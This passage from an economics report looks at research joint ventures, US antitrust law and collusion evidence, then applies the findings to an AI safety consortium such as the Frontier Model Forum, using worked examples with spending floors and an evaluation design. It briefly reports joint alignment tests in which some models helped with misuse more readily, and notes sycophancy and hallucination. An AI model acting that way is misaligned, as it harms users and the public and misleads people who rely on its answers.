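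### What US antitrust law allows

A consortium can also harm customers if its members use it to raise prices. Most of the evidence on this comes from ventures that registered under the US National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. Congress passed the law to help American companies compete with foreign companies, especially Japanese ones, by reducing the antitrust risk of joint research.

To qualify, firms must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission of the venture's members and main research aims, and report later changes. The law covers work from theoretical analysis to testing basic engineering techniques, and the exchange of research information.

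Registration brings two main benefits. Courts must weigh the venture's benefits against any harm to competition (the "rule of reason"), rather than treating it as illegal regardless of its effects. Members that lose a private antitrust lawsuit over the venture also pay only for the damage they caused, instead of the usual three times that amount.

In 1993, Congress extended these protections to joint production and renamed the law the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Neither version gives members immunity, so the government can still challenge a registered venture, and competitors that use its meetings to fix prices or divide up customers still break the law.

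### How joint research could lead to higher prices

Models of joint research usually assume that members keep competing for sales, but economists have described several ways in which cooperation on research could reduce that competition. Sovinsky, in *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* (2022), notes that joint research gives firms an opportunity to exchange information and coordinate their strategies. It may also give them shared assets, so a firm that undercuts its partners' prices could lose the benefits of the partnership. Sharing research can also make firms' costs more alike, which may make it easier for them to agree on a price.

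In a model by Lambertini, Poddar and Sasaki, however, developing a product together can make collusion less stable. Levy found in another model that restricting joint ventures may do little to prevent unspoken collusion if firms can still share technology in other ways, such as licensing.

Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2014), in *Collusion through Joint R&D*, proposed a way to detect collusion without data on prices or costs. Members whose costs fall will normally sell more and take market share from outsiders. Members that collude will sell less to raise the price, and outsiders will expand to fill part of the gap, so the members' market share will fall.

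In this invented example, three firms make the same product at a cost of $20 a unit, and the price in dollars is 100 minus their total output. Two of them form a consortium. The figures leave out the cost of the research.

| | Price | Members' total output | Outsider's output | Members' market share | Outsider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the consortium | $40 | 40 | 20 | 67% | $400 |
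| Members' unit cost falls by $5 and they compete | $37.50 | 45 | 17.5 | 72% | $306 |
| Members' unit cost falls by $5 and they collude | $45 | 30 | 25 | 55% | $625 |
| Members' unit cost falls by $20 and they collude | $40 | 40 | 20 | 67% | $400 |

If the two members collude, joint research has to save them at least $20 a unit to leave customers no worse off than before the consortium. This equals each member's original profit per unit. With three equal members, the saving would have to be twice the original profit per unit, so collusion in a larger group is more likely to harm customers.

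An outside firm earns most when the members collude, because it benefits from the higher price without having to restrict its own sales. A rise in outsiders' profits therefore does not prove that they have learned anything. But collusion is unlikely to explain Horrigan's results, because share prices gained most at companies that used a lot of chips, and higher chip prices would tend to hurt those companies.

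When members compete, the outsider loses almost a quarter of its profit even though customers pay less. The price would fall further, to $36.25, if the outsider received the same $5 saving. Röller, Siebert and Tombak argue in *Strategic Choice of Partners* that firms may form joint ventures partly to exclude rivals in this way, and they found support for this in data on registered US ventures. The market-share test cannot detect this motive, because under that test members' growing share counts as a sign of greater efficiency.

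### What happened to members' market shares

In the working paper of the same title, Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2010) used all 785 ventures registered from 1985 to 1999. They matched 1,013 of the participating firms to company accounts and compared them with firms in the same industries that had not joined a venture. Their regression controlled for a firm's market share in the previous year, its research spending and lasting differences between firms. Their instruments for joining included earlier patents and company size.

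Firms often belonged to several ventures, so Duso and colleagues calculated the share of each firm's competitors that it met in at least one venture. In 1999, for example, Chevron met 9 of its 31 competitors across all its ventures but no more than 5 in any one. A quarter of the networks counted as small and a quarter as large. Firms in large networks met 39 per cent of their competitors on average.

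| Type of venture or network | Change in market share, percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Any venture | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Venture without competitors | 3.37 | 1.98 |
| Venture with at least one competitor | −0.17 | 0.57 |
| Small network of competitors | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Medium network of competitors | −0.93 | 0.54 |
| Large network of competitors | −2.82 | 1.35 |

Joint research among competitors shows no clear sign of collusion on average, but firms in large networks lost market share. Duso and colleagues estimate that collusion starts to outweigh the savings from joint research once a firm meets more than 18 per cent of its competitors in research ventures. The median industry in their data had 34 firms, so a firm would cross this threshold by meeting 6 of the other 33. Of the 678 firms that joined ventures with competitors, 198 were above the threshold at some point. Texas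 Instruments, a SEMATECH member, was just below it in 1997, at 17.3 per cent.

The gain of 3.37 points in ventures without competitors is only 1.7 standard errors from zero, so it is not significant at the 5 per cent level on the usual two-sided test, although Duso and colleagues say it is.

The loss in large networks passes that test, but its size is hard to believe. An estimated 91 per cent of a firm's market share carries over to the next year, so the loss from continued membership builds up to 2.82 / (1 − 0.913), or about 32 percentage points. That is twice the market share of the average firm in a large network, which was 16 per cent. Even with the lowest carry-over rate in the 95 per cent confidence interval, the loss would be about 14 points, nearly the average firm's whole share. Some of the measured loss therefore probably has another cause.

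Firms may join many ventures because they are already losing market share. American chip makers, for example, founded SEMATECH after losing share to Japanese firms. The instruments are meant to correct for this, but being an old company in a changing industry may lead a large firm with many patents both to join ventures and to lose customers to newer firms. Duso and colleagues found that patents did not predict market share in industries without joint ventures, but those industries may have been less exposed to new competitors.

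Large groups might also be inefficient. Duso and colleagues tested this by looking at ventures whose members did not compete with each other, where firms in medium and large networks gained 4.6 and 3.7 points, respectively. If size alone made cooperation inefficient, those firms should have done badly too. But competitors have more reason to withhold knowledge from each other, so a large group of rivals could still work worse than a large group of firms in different industries.

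Members might lose market share without agreeing on prices. When spillovers are low, firms that set research budgets together may agree to do less research, and outsiders that keep investing can then overtake them. Duso and colleagues control for research spending, but it has almost no effect on market share in their regression, so the control would remove little of this loss. Customers would still be worse off, but investigators looking for price-fixing would find none.

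Duso and colleagues report that a study of the American semiconductor industry by Gugler and Siebert found that joint ventures raised members' market share by 0.52 percentage points. In a laboratory experiment by Suetens, by contrast, cooperation on research made it easier for participants to collude on prices. Researchers can assign people to cooperate at random in an experiment, which avoids the selection problem, but the participants do not face prison for fixing prices.

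Duso and colleagues recommend that authorities examine the actual effects of large networks of competitors rather than apply one rule to all joint research. They also point out that members below the 18 per cent threshold might fix prices and still save enough on costs to leave customers better off, although price-fixing is illegal even when customers benefit.

### Did firms join to collude?

Sovinsky, who previously published as Michelle Goeree, tested whether firms joined ventures partly to collude. She used a change in how the US Justice Department treated firms that confessed. From 1993, the first member of a cartel to report it automatically avoided criminal charges if no investigation had begun, and could still avoid them if one had. The policy also protected the firm's directors and employees. In 1994, the department added a policy for individuals who reported on their own.

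These changes made collusion riskier, because any partner could escape punishment by confessing first. Applications for leniency rose from about one a year to more than one a month. If some firms had been joining research ventures partly to collude, fewer should have joined after the changes, whereas the rate should have stayed the same if firms joined only for the research.

Using data on ventures formed from 1986 to 2001, Sovinsky estimated that the policy reduced the average probability of joining a venture by 41 per cent among computer and semiconductor makers, 34 per cent among telecommunications firms and 33 per cent among oil refiners. These are relative changes, so a 41 per cent drop would reduce a 10 per cent chance of joining to 5.9 per cent. In their 2019 version of the paper, Sovinsky and Helland reported an average drop of 30 per cent.

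The estimates vary widely, from 21 to 90 per cent for computer and semiconductor makers. Sovinsky defined markets in several ways because official industry codes can group together firms that do not compete, a problem that also weakens the market-share study. She found a significant effect under every definition.

The main difficulty is that the policy applied to every firm in the country, so there is no unaffected group from which to estimate how many would have joined without it. Firms may have lost interest in joint research in the mid-1990s for other reasons, such as the deregulation of telecommunications. Sovinsky therefore also tested whether the policy had a different effect on ventures whose members had more market power, and so more to gain from collusion. This helps, but firms with more market power may also have responded differently to other changes in their industries.

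Honest firms may also have become more cautious. Fines rose sharply after the change, and a company that planned no collusion might still have avoided regular meetings with competitors for fear that a partner would accuse it. Participation would then have fallen even if the ventures had served only research. Sovinsky concludes only that the results are consistent with joint ventures serving a collusive function at least in part.

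Both studies rely on ventures registered under the 1984 law, and neither includes data on the prices members charged. A stronger test would track members' prices in markets where they compete with each other and compare them with the same firms' prices elsewhere. If members were colluding, prices should rise relative to costs only in the markets they share.

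## What the evidence predicts for an AI safety consortium

Companies that build the most advanced AI models compete for customers, but they share many safety problems. Each needs to know whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, whether users can get around its safeguards, and whether the model does what its developers intended. Every model needs its own checks, but developers could use the same tests and learn from one another's mistakes. They could therefore form a safety research consortium, although the bodies they have set up so far are much smaller and share less than SEMATECH did.

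### What existing bodies pool

The nearest equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and the Forum's director listed the same six members in testimony to Congress in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026). According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members pay fees that fund the organisation, and their representatives sit on its board.

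The members pool little money. Operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). If the six members paid equal fees, each contributed about $500,000 in 2025, while SEMATECH's largest members paid $15 million a year. The Forum's 2024 *Membership* criteria require a company to support the Forum financially for at least three years but set no minimum for the company's own safety research.

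The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, which the four founding companies and several philanthropic donors set up in late 2023 with about $12 million. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* shows that the second round went entirely to outside organisations, including Apollo Research, the California Institute of Technology and the University of Toronto. One grantee, SecureBio, developed a test of 322 questions on practical virology problems, which developers can use to check how much a model could help with dangerous laboratory work. At most about $2.8 million remains, which is reserved for narrow projects on urgent problems, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page.

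Members of the Frontier Model Forum share findings more than they pool money. In March 2025 they all signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from attackers and dangerous capabilities. Their experts and lawyers spent a year defining what it would cover, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The Forum believes the exchange has helped members make their models safer, but gives no figures.

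Much of the Forum's other work produces common standards. Its *Publications* include 18 short briefs up to July 2026, most of which classify risks or describe good practice. More recently, the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* set out a system for rating how dangerous a jailbreak is in cybersecurity, based on what the jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works across tasks, and how easily someone could find and use it.

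The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, runs a much broader consortium. NIST announced it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which brought together more than 280 organisations. In May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety" from the name and shifted the work towards measurement, innovation and wider use of AI. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members sign a research agreement and contribute expertise, products, data or models. Six groups work on subjects such as draft standards for testing AI, templates for documenting it, and ways to measure chemical and biological risks. Members therefore pool staff time and materials, mainly to produce standards and measurement methods.

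Developers have also exchanged findings without a permanent organisation. In mid-2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results in August. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model seemed seriously misaligned, but that several other OpenAI models helped with misuse more readily than o3 did. The companies shared their findings but did not pool a research budget.

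Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another standards body, which they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it is modeled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The planned body would be a research consortium only if it also paid for research.

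Nobody appears to have evaluated any of these bodies econometrically. The Forum's annual report lists publications, meetings and grants, which show what it did but not what members would have done without it. Its fees, about $500,000 per member, are also too small to visibly affect the research budgets of companies like Google and Microsoft.

### Arguments for and against pooling safety research

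The joint tests came partly from a concern about secrecy. Anthropic explains that companies do much of the research on testing whether models behave as intended, but publish it late or never. Researchers then learn less from each other and can develop blind spots. A second company may find a problem that the developer's own tests were not designed to catch, so the argument for joint tests is more about gaining new knowledge than saving money.

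The Frontier Model Forum (2026) likewise argues, in its brief on information sharing and incident response, that developers should pool what they know about specific risks. It thinks they could learn from cybersecurity, where companies have more experience exchanging information about threats. Its case for a common jailbreak rating is closer to the sharing hypothesis, because without one, companies may each assess the same jailbreak and spend money on minor problems before serious ones.

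Critics worry that cooperation would protect large developers from competition. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that rivals could discuss safety. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both an exemption and new regulations, because the regulations could keep out new competitors. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, who objects to a few companies writing the rules for AI under a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

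Others doubt that developers need to coordinate or that the law stops them from doing so. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that companies already have strong reasons to proceed safely, while Elon Musk of xAI wanted competing companies to test one another's models before release. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety.

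A 2014 policy statement from the two federal antitrust agencies supports Kanter's view for some kinds of cooperation. The agencies said companies could usually exchange technical information about cyberattacks if they left out prices, costs and business plans. Sharing jailbreaks is similar. However, Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* warns that the statement does not settle whether developers may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that an agreement to slow development could look like an agreement to restrict output, and that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers only partial protection. The question was still open in November 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether such agreements needed special treatment.

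A consortium that commits its members to a safety budget would be in a less certain legal position than one that only shares test results, because competitors would be agreeing on how to spend money. A minimum budget is easier to defend than an agreement to delay products, because it does not limit what members can sell. Members could reduce the legal risk further by reporting their spending to an independent auditor, who would tell the others only whether each company had met the minimum. They could also ask the Justice Department to review the plan before they started.

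### How AI developers compare with earlier consortia

Members of the Forum must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, so their technology is probably more similar than in the average Japanese consortium, where technological proximity was 0.47. Similarity makes results easier to reuse. For example, a prompt that defeats one chatbot's safeguards may also work on another. Japanese firms patented more in consortia with similar members, so leading developers in a consortium together should learn more than average from joint research. Members of the NIST consortium should learn less because they are more varied, and include a bank lobby, Boeing and a seed company.

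The evidence justifies moderate confidence in the direction of the predicted effect, but little confidence in its size. The benefit of similarity nearly disappeared in one version of the American estimates. Nobody has measured how similar AI developers' safety research is. A researcher could do so by applying the formula for technological proximity to the topics of the developers' published papers, though this would miss the work they keep secret.

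The same developers are also close rivals, which should make cooperation harder. Suppose their technological proximity and their product-market proximity, counting only AI products, are both 0.9. The Japanese average for product-market proximity was 0.17. On Branstetter and Sakakibara's estimates, the greater technological similarity would raise patenting by 31 per cent and the greater rivalry would reduce it by 29 per cent, leaving members with 7 per cent fewer patents than in an average consortium.

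These figures show only that rivalry could cancel the benefit of similar technology. The calculation assumes a level of rivalry more than four standard deviations above the Japanese average, and the estimate for rivalry was not robust even within the range of the data. Rivalry is more certain to limit what developers share. The Forum's members exchange information about attacks and agree on good practice, but they pay outsiders to do the AI Safety Fund's research. Competitors in Majewski's sample made similar choices, at least in small ventures.

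Whether a consortium does basic research may matter more. Members of Japanese consortia patented most when the research was basic. In AI safety, basic research could mean studying how a model produces its outputs or how people can supervise a system with more knowledge than they have. The Forum and NIST mostly produce tests, ratings and standards, so the Japanese evidence gives less reason to expect discoveries from them than from a consortium for basic safety research.

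This prediction deserves low to moderate confidence because it rests on managers' ratings of their own projects, and because a standard can be valuable even if it leads to no discoveries. The Japanese consortia lasted about seven years on average. A safety method designed for today's models may not work on models seven years from now, so basic research would have to produce principles that still apply when the technology changes.

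The effect of a consortium also depends on how much developers learn from each other without one. Anthropic's account suggests that spillovers are high for research that companies publish and low for the rest. When results are public, each developer can wait for others to fund the research, so a joint commitment to fund it should increase the amount done. For unpublished work, the main benefit would be access to results members could not otherwise see. But if members pooled those results and kept separate budgets, each would have less reason to fund its own research, as Kamien and colleagues' model predicts.

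In AI, spillovers also include the effects of accidents. If one company's model causes serious harm, customers and governments may lose trust in the whole industry. Research that prevents the accident would then raise other developers' profits even if they learned nothing from it. Under Katz and Ordover's rule, joint decisions should increase such research. The direction of this prediction deserves moderate confidence because several economic models imply it, but economists have not measured the spillover rate for AI safety research.

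It is harder to predict whether joint research would replace members' own research. If six companies each need a test of virology knowledge, one shared test could replace most of the work in six separate projects. Sharing a jailbreak has the opposite effect, because every member learns of a weakness that its own engineers may need to fix. An outside test of a company's model could also reveal a problem that leads to months of further research.

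Sakakibara's results suggest that the leading developers would mostly replace their own research with the consortium's, since Japanese firms were more likely to cut their research when members had similar capabilities. But those consortia did not study a technology that changed as quickly as AI, and new models create new problems to work on. Members would most likely spend less on building tests and more on fixing what the tests find, but confidence in this prediction is low, and the effect on their total spending cannot be predicted reliably.

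### A safety budget with and without a floor

An example shows why it matters whether a consortium's research replaces its members' own. Suppose six developers each spend $100 million a year on safety research, and they form a consortium to which each pays $10 million a year. With no subsidy, the consortium spends $60 million a year. Its research has a usefulness of 0.5, which means that each dollar it spends is worth as much to every member as 50 cents of that member's own research.

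Each developer receives $30 million of useful research for its $10 million in dues. Under pure sharing it still wants $100 million of effective research, so it cuts its own work to $70 million, and its total spending, including dues, falls to $80 million. No developer knows more about safety than before, but the industry saves $120 million a year, a 20 per cent cut.

The developers could instead agree on minimum safety spending or reinvest what they save. The table gives the results for each developer in millions of dollars a year.

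| | Dues | Own research | Total spending | Effective research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No consortium | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pure sharing | 10 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
| Floor of 100 on total spending | 10 | 90 | 100 | 120 |
| Floor of 100 on own research | 10 | 100 | 110 | 130 |
| Savings reinvested in the consortium | 30 | 70 | 100 | 160 |

A floor on total spending raises effective research by 20 per cent without raising spending above its pre-consortium level. A developer that voluntarily reinvested its savings in its own laboratory would get the same result. A floor on each developer's own research spending increases total spending by the full amount of the dues, the most that Irwin and Klenow's commitment hypothesis allows.

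Reinvesting the savings in the consortium appears much more effective, because all six members benefit from each dollar. But the $160 million in the last row depends on the consortium being able to triple its budget without running out of topics that matter to every member. If the extra money had a usefulness of only 0.2, effective research would be $124 million. If its usefulness were below one-sixth, members would do better to spend the savings in their own laboratories. The members would also have to agree on the higher dues, since a developer that paid extra alone would get only 50 cents of benefit from each extra dollar.

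A usefulness of 0.5 is also optimistic. Irwin and Klenow's estimate for SEMATECH implied a usefulness of about 0.09. At that level, each developer would receive research worth only $5.4 million for its $10 million contribution. If a developer's total budget stayed at $100 million, its effective research would fall to $95.4 million. A floor on total spending therefore increases safety research only if the consortium does work that members can use.

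The floor would also have to rise as the industry grew. Suppose that, without a consortium, each developer would have increased its safety research to $150 million the next year. With the original dues, it could reach that level by spending $120 million on its own research and $10 million on dues. Because $120 million is well above a $100 million floor, the floor would no longer prevent the $20 million cut. A floor set as a share of each developer's total research spending would work better.

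### Benefits to the public and to products

A developer choosing a safety budget compares the cost with what it could lose from accidents, lawsuits and unhappy customers. It has less reason to count harm to people who cannot make it pay. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, the damage could far exceed the developer's total value. Developers are therefore likely to do less safety research than would be best for the public, and a consortium based only on sharing does not change how much they do. It may make the public worse off if members spend the savings on building more powerful models sooner.

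Suppose that another dollar of effective research is worth $1 to a developer that already has $100 million of it, and that this value falls steadily to 80 cents at $120 million. The floor on total spending then makes each developer spend $20 million more than it would under pure sharing, for research worth $18 million to it. The six companies together lose $12 million. If each dollar of that research also brings the public $2 in benefits, the public gains $40 million per developer, or $240 million in total.

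Each developer would still be $18 million better off than with no consortium, so a government could make the floor a condition of its support without driving members away. That condition might be necessary, because members that set their budgets together consider how their research affects one another but still have little reason to consider the public. The figures for public benefit are invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the real ones. But the case for commitment holds as long as the public gains more than the developers lose.

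The case is less clear for safety research that also improves products. OpenAI (2025), reporting its side of the joint tests, noted that its newer model, GPT-5, was much better on sycophancy (agreeing with users too readily) and hallucination (stating false things as fact). Both can cause harm, but customers also prefer a chatbot that gives correct answers, so developers would work on these problems without being asked.

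A floor may then produce little new research. A developer that had planned to spend $20 million on reducing hallucinations as part of its product budget could call that work safety research and meet the floor without doing any more. Members would also have more to lose by sharing the results, since a more reliable model can take customers from rivals. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, firms that set research budgets together do less research when spillovers are low. Members that set budgets for this research together might likewise agree to do less of it, which would leave customers with worse products.

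Some safety research could also help developers build more powerful models faster. A method that makes a model follow complicated instructions more reliably might prevent accidents but also let the model carry out longer tasks, including dangerous ones. Its net benefit to the public would therefore be smaller than its safety benefit.

A consortium with a spending floor would therefore be easiest to justify for research that protects the public but helps sell few products, such as tests for knowledge of biological weapons. The Forum concentrates on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, and research on these mostly fits that description. Cybersecurity is a partial exception because customers will pay for models that find weaknesses in their software.

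### How to evaluate a safety consortium

Six developers are too few for the usual comparison of members with non-members. Companies outside the Forum also differ from those inside it and can read much of what it publishes. A better approach would be to compare research topics the consortium takes up with those it does not, within the same developer and year.

Patents would be a poor measure of safety innovation, because a company may publish a safety method or keep it confidential without patenting it. A researcher could instead count new methods, such as a test for a dangerous capability or a technique for blocking jailbreaks. Developers usually publish a system card with an important new model, describing how they tested it. To get some idea of a method's value, the researcher could count how many companies other than its inventor report using it in these cards within two years.

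The main regression would be

*y*<sub>ikt</sub> = *a*<sub>ik</sub> + *c*<sub>it</sub> + *b* × *Taken*<sub>kt</sub> + *e*<sub>ikt</sub>

where *y* is the number of methods that developer *i* produces on topic *k* in year *t*. *Taken* equals 1 once the consortium has started work on the topic. The fixed effects *a* and *c* remove a developer's lasting interest in a topic and anything that changes all of its safety research in a year, such as a stricter publication policy. The estimate *b* shows whether a developer's output rises more on the topics that the consortium takes up. The same regression could use adoptions as the outcome.

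The dates of the Forum's briefs show roughly when it took up each topic. For example, it published its first brief on biological safety tests in December 2024 and one on monitoring models' written reasoning in January 2026. The Forum's internal records would give better dates, because work begins before publication. They would also show which topics its members considered and rejected, which would make a better comparison group than topics nobody proposed.

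Like the Japanese ministries, a consortium may choose topics that are about to grow anyway. A lottery would deal with this problem better than data from earlier years. Members could list 12 topics, pick 6 at random to start immediately, and start the other 6 two years later. A consortium with a small staff would have to delay some topics anyway, so the lottery would add little delay.

There are 924 ways to choose 6 topics from 12. The researcher could calculate the estimate for each and check how many are at least as large as the estimate for the actual choice. This test works with few topics and does not treat six developers' work on the same topic as six independent pieces of evidence.

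But only a large effect would be detectable. Suppose each developer at first produces an average of two methods a year on every topic, and this later rises to five on the topics that the consortium takes up and four on the others. The estimated effect is then one method per developer per year. If the change varies across topics with a standard deviation of 1.5 methods, the estimate would have to be about 1.9 to be statistically significant. An estimate of 1 would reach significance only with about 40 topics. Dividing broad topics into narrower ones would help only if developers make separate decisions about them.

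The count of methods should distinguish new ideas from repeated work. Two experts who do not know which topics the consortium chose could judge whether each method does something new or largely repeats another developer's. Members would also need to report how much staff time they spend on each topic, which they could do confidentially to an outside researcher. The table shows what to expect on the consortium's topics compared with other topics, counting the consortium's own methods.

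| | New methods | Repeated methods | Staff time on members' own projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing | No change | Fewer | Falls |
| Commitment to joint projects | More | No clear change | No change |
| Complementarity | More | No clear change | Rises |
| Members leave the work to each other | Fewer | Fewer | Falls |

Members may share a method in confidence instead of publishing it, which would make a successful consortium look like a failure if it were judged by publications. The outside researcher would therefore need a confidential list of unpublished methods, collected in the same way for topics the consortium covers and topics it doesn't.

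The researcher would also have to check whether staff had only moved between topics. If a developer has ten people on each of two topics and moves two from one to the other, which the consortium chose, the chosen topic ends up with four more people than the other, but the total is unchanged. Because *c* removes any change in a developer's total output, the regression can't show whether the consortium increased safety research as a whole. The staff records would show any change in the total, but not whether it would have happened anyway.

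The Forum's information sharing is easier to evaluate because speed matters more than the number of new methods. Outside testers could try newly discovered jailbreaks on members' and non-members' models each week and record how long each one kept working. The Forum's rating system would help them compare jailbreaks of similar severity. The Forum also plans to try sharing with non-member developers. If it started sharing with them at different times, preferably in random order, the testers could see whether each company then fixed jailbreaks faster.

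The AI Safety Fund could compare its grantees with applicants it narrowly rejected. It chose the 11 recipients in its second round from more than 100 proposals, so many applicants probably had projects of similar quality. This comparison would measure how much the grants helped outside researchers. To learn whether the grants also changed what the Forum's members do, the fund would have to track which developers adopted each group's methods.
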